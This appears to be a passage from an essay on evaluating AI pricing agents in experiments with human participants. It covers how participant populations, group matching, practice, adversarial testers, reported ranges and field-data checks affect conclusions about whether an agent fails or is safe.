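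The calculation also assumes that sellers meet at random, but the result depends on who competes with whom. If 30% of sellers were undercutters and they all sold in the same markets, prices would stay high in 70% of markets. If they were spread out so that no market had more than one, prices would stay high in only 10%.

People also change their play in response to others. If an undercutter gave up when both of the other sellers kept returning to the high price, markets with one undercutter would recover, and high prices would survive in 78% of groups in the test and 97% in deployment. But one undercutter could just as plausibly turn the other two into undercutters for good. The tester can't determine from records of individuals which of these would happen, so the test has to include different kinds of groups.

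An experiment with chess players, which Fréchette describes, shows how much a player's choices can depend on their partner. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Continuing costs a player money if the other stops immediately, but earns them more if the game goes on longer. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that expert chess players almost always stopped at once when they played each other, but did so less often when they played students. Students who moved first also stopped at once more often against chess players than against other students. A later experiment by Levitt and colleagues found that chess players behaved much like students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

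### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to recruit people who do the job in question. They are expensive and hard to find, so economists have ended up studying sports-card dealers and tree planters. Such experiments are also difficult for other teams to repeat, and the conflicting results with chess players show why repetition matters. Professionals may do better when the instructions use the language of their work. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the managers came closer to the theoretical prediction when the instructions mentioned factories and contracts than when they used neutral terms. A pricing test with professionals should probably refer to shops and customers, and give each participant the information they would normally have.

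A cheaper option is to let participants practise until their behaviour is stable and analyse only what comes afterwards, as researchers do in economic experiments with rats and pigeons. For example, a tester could continue until the average price in each matching group has barely changed for two supergames. That can take a while, since prices among Werner's groups of three people were still rising in their last supergame. If an agent will also meet beginners, the tester should report the early rounds too, because practice removes the mistakes that beginners would make.

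Testers can also form groups deliberately, by measuring participants' skill or willingness to cooperate in a separate task and then putting similar or different people together. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Tai and colleagues in which people traded against algorithms. Those with better working memory earned more, especially in complicated markets, so a short memory test could be useful for sorting traders. With two types of people and three seats, there are four possible groups, and running twenty of each takes 240 people. With three types, there are ten possible groups, which takes 600 people. The tester also needs to check that the sorting task predicts how people behave in the real test.

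Testers can also pay some participants to exploit the agents, for example with a bonus for every point an agent loses. These participants would look for ways to exploit them that ordinary participants have no reason to seek, such as the repeated undercutting that left Werner's agent with little profit. A few such people can be enough to find a serious fault, but their results don't show how many ordinary users would discover it, so the tester should keep those results out of any average.

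When the deployed population is uncertain, testers should report a range, because a single number would imply more certainty than they have. In the example with three sellers, a tester who thinks 10% to 30% of people undercut should report that high prices survive in 34% to 73% of markets. The range should be wider if sellers may not meet at random.

When an agent reacts to what people do, students might not give one end of such a range, which is how Snowberg and Yariv suggest using them. If everyone in Werner's markets had chosen the most profitable strategy, the price would have been higher than it was against one agent and lower than it was against two. More sophisticated participants can therefore move the result in either direction, so the tester has to try several populations to find the ends of the range.

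Researchers can check the final result against field data. Werner compares his two-seller markets with the German petrol stations whose margins rose by 28%. In his experiment, prices were 60% higher with two agents than with two people, or 40% higher than with experienced people. His sellers have no costs, so their price is also their margin. The pattern is the same and the sizes are not wildly different, which is encouraging. But the petrol algorithms are secret, so the results could agree for different reasons. This check is also possible only after deployment.

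### Showing that a failure is possible, common or absent

Participants don't need to be representative if the aim is only to show that a failure can happen. Some of Werner's participants made a profit by undercutting two agents, which showed that people could exploit those agents, whatever the average seller would do. The same applies to price bubbles, which student traders have produced in laboratories since the 1980s. In *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020) ran 116 markets with 412 professionals and 502 students, and found that bubbles could form among professionals too when a lot of money flowed into the market or was there from the start.

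The reply holds only if the people in deployment are able to do what the participants did. A failure that occurs only after hundreds of rounds with the same partner matters little for agents that meet each person once.

Estimating how often a failure happens requires much more. The groups have to resemble real ones in who takes part and how they are mixed, and the stakes, information and length of play have to be close enough to those in deployment that the differences don't change the result. Comparing two agents is easier, because many of the errors affect both. But the results from Japan suggest that the size of a difference can change with the participants, and an agent that is better with patient partners may be worse with impatient ones.

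Declaring a system safe is the most demanding conclusion, because it concerns people who were not in the test. Suppose that an agent fails whenever a group of three includes someone with an unusual habit, such as proposing a fixed price in the chat. If 1% of the population that the tester samples has this habit, a test with 20 groups has a 55% chance of finding no failures. The tester would then conclude, using the earlier formula for rare failures, with 95% confidence that at most 14% of groups fail. If 10% of people in deployment have the habit, 27% of groups will fail. The formula holds only for groups drawn from the population that the tester sampled. Testing more groups from that population would make the failure easier to find, but would still underestimate how common it will be in deployment. To support a claim of safety, the tester also has to look for people with habits that the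 first participants lacked, and include some whose job is to make the agent fail.
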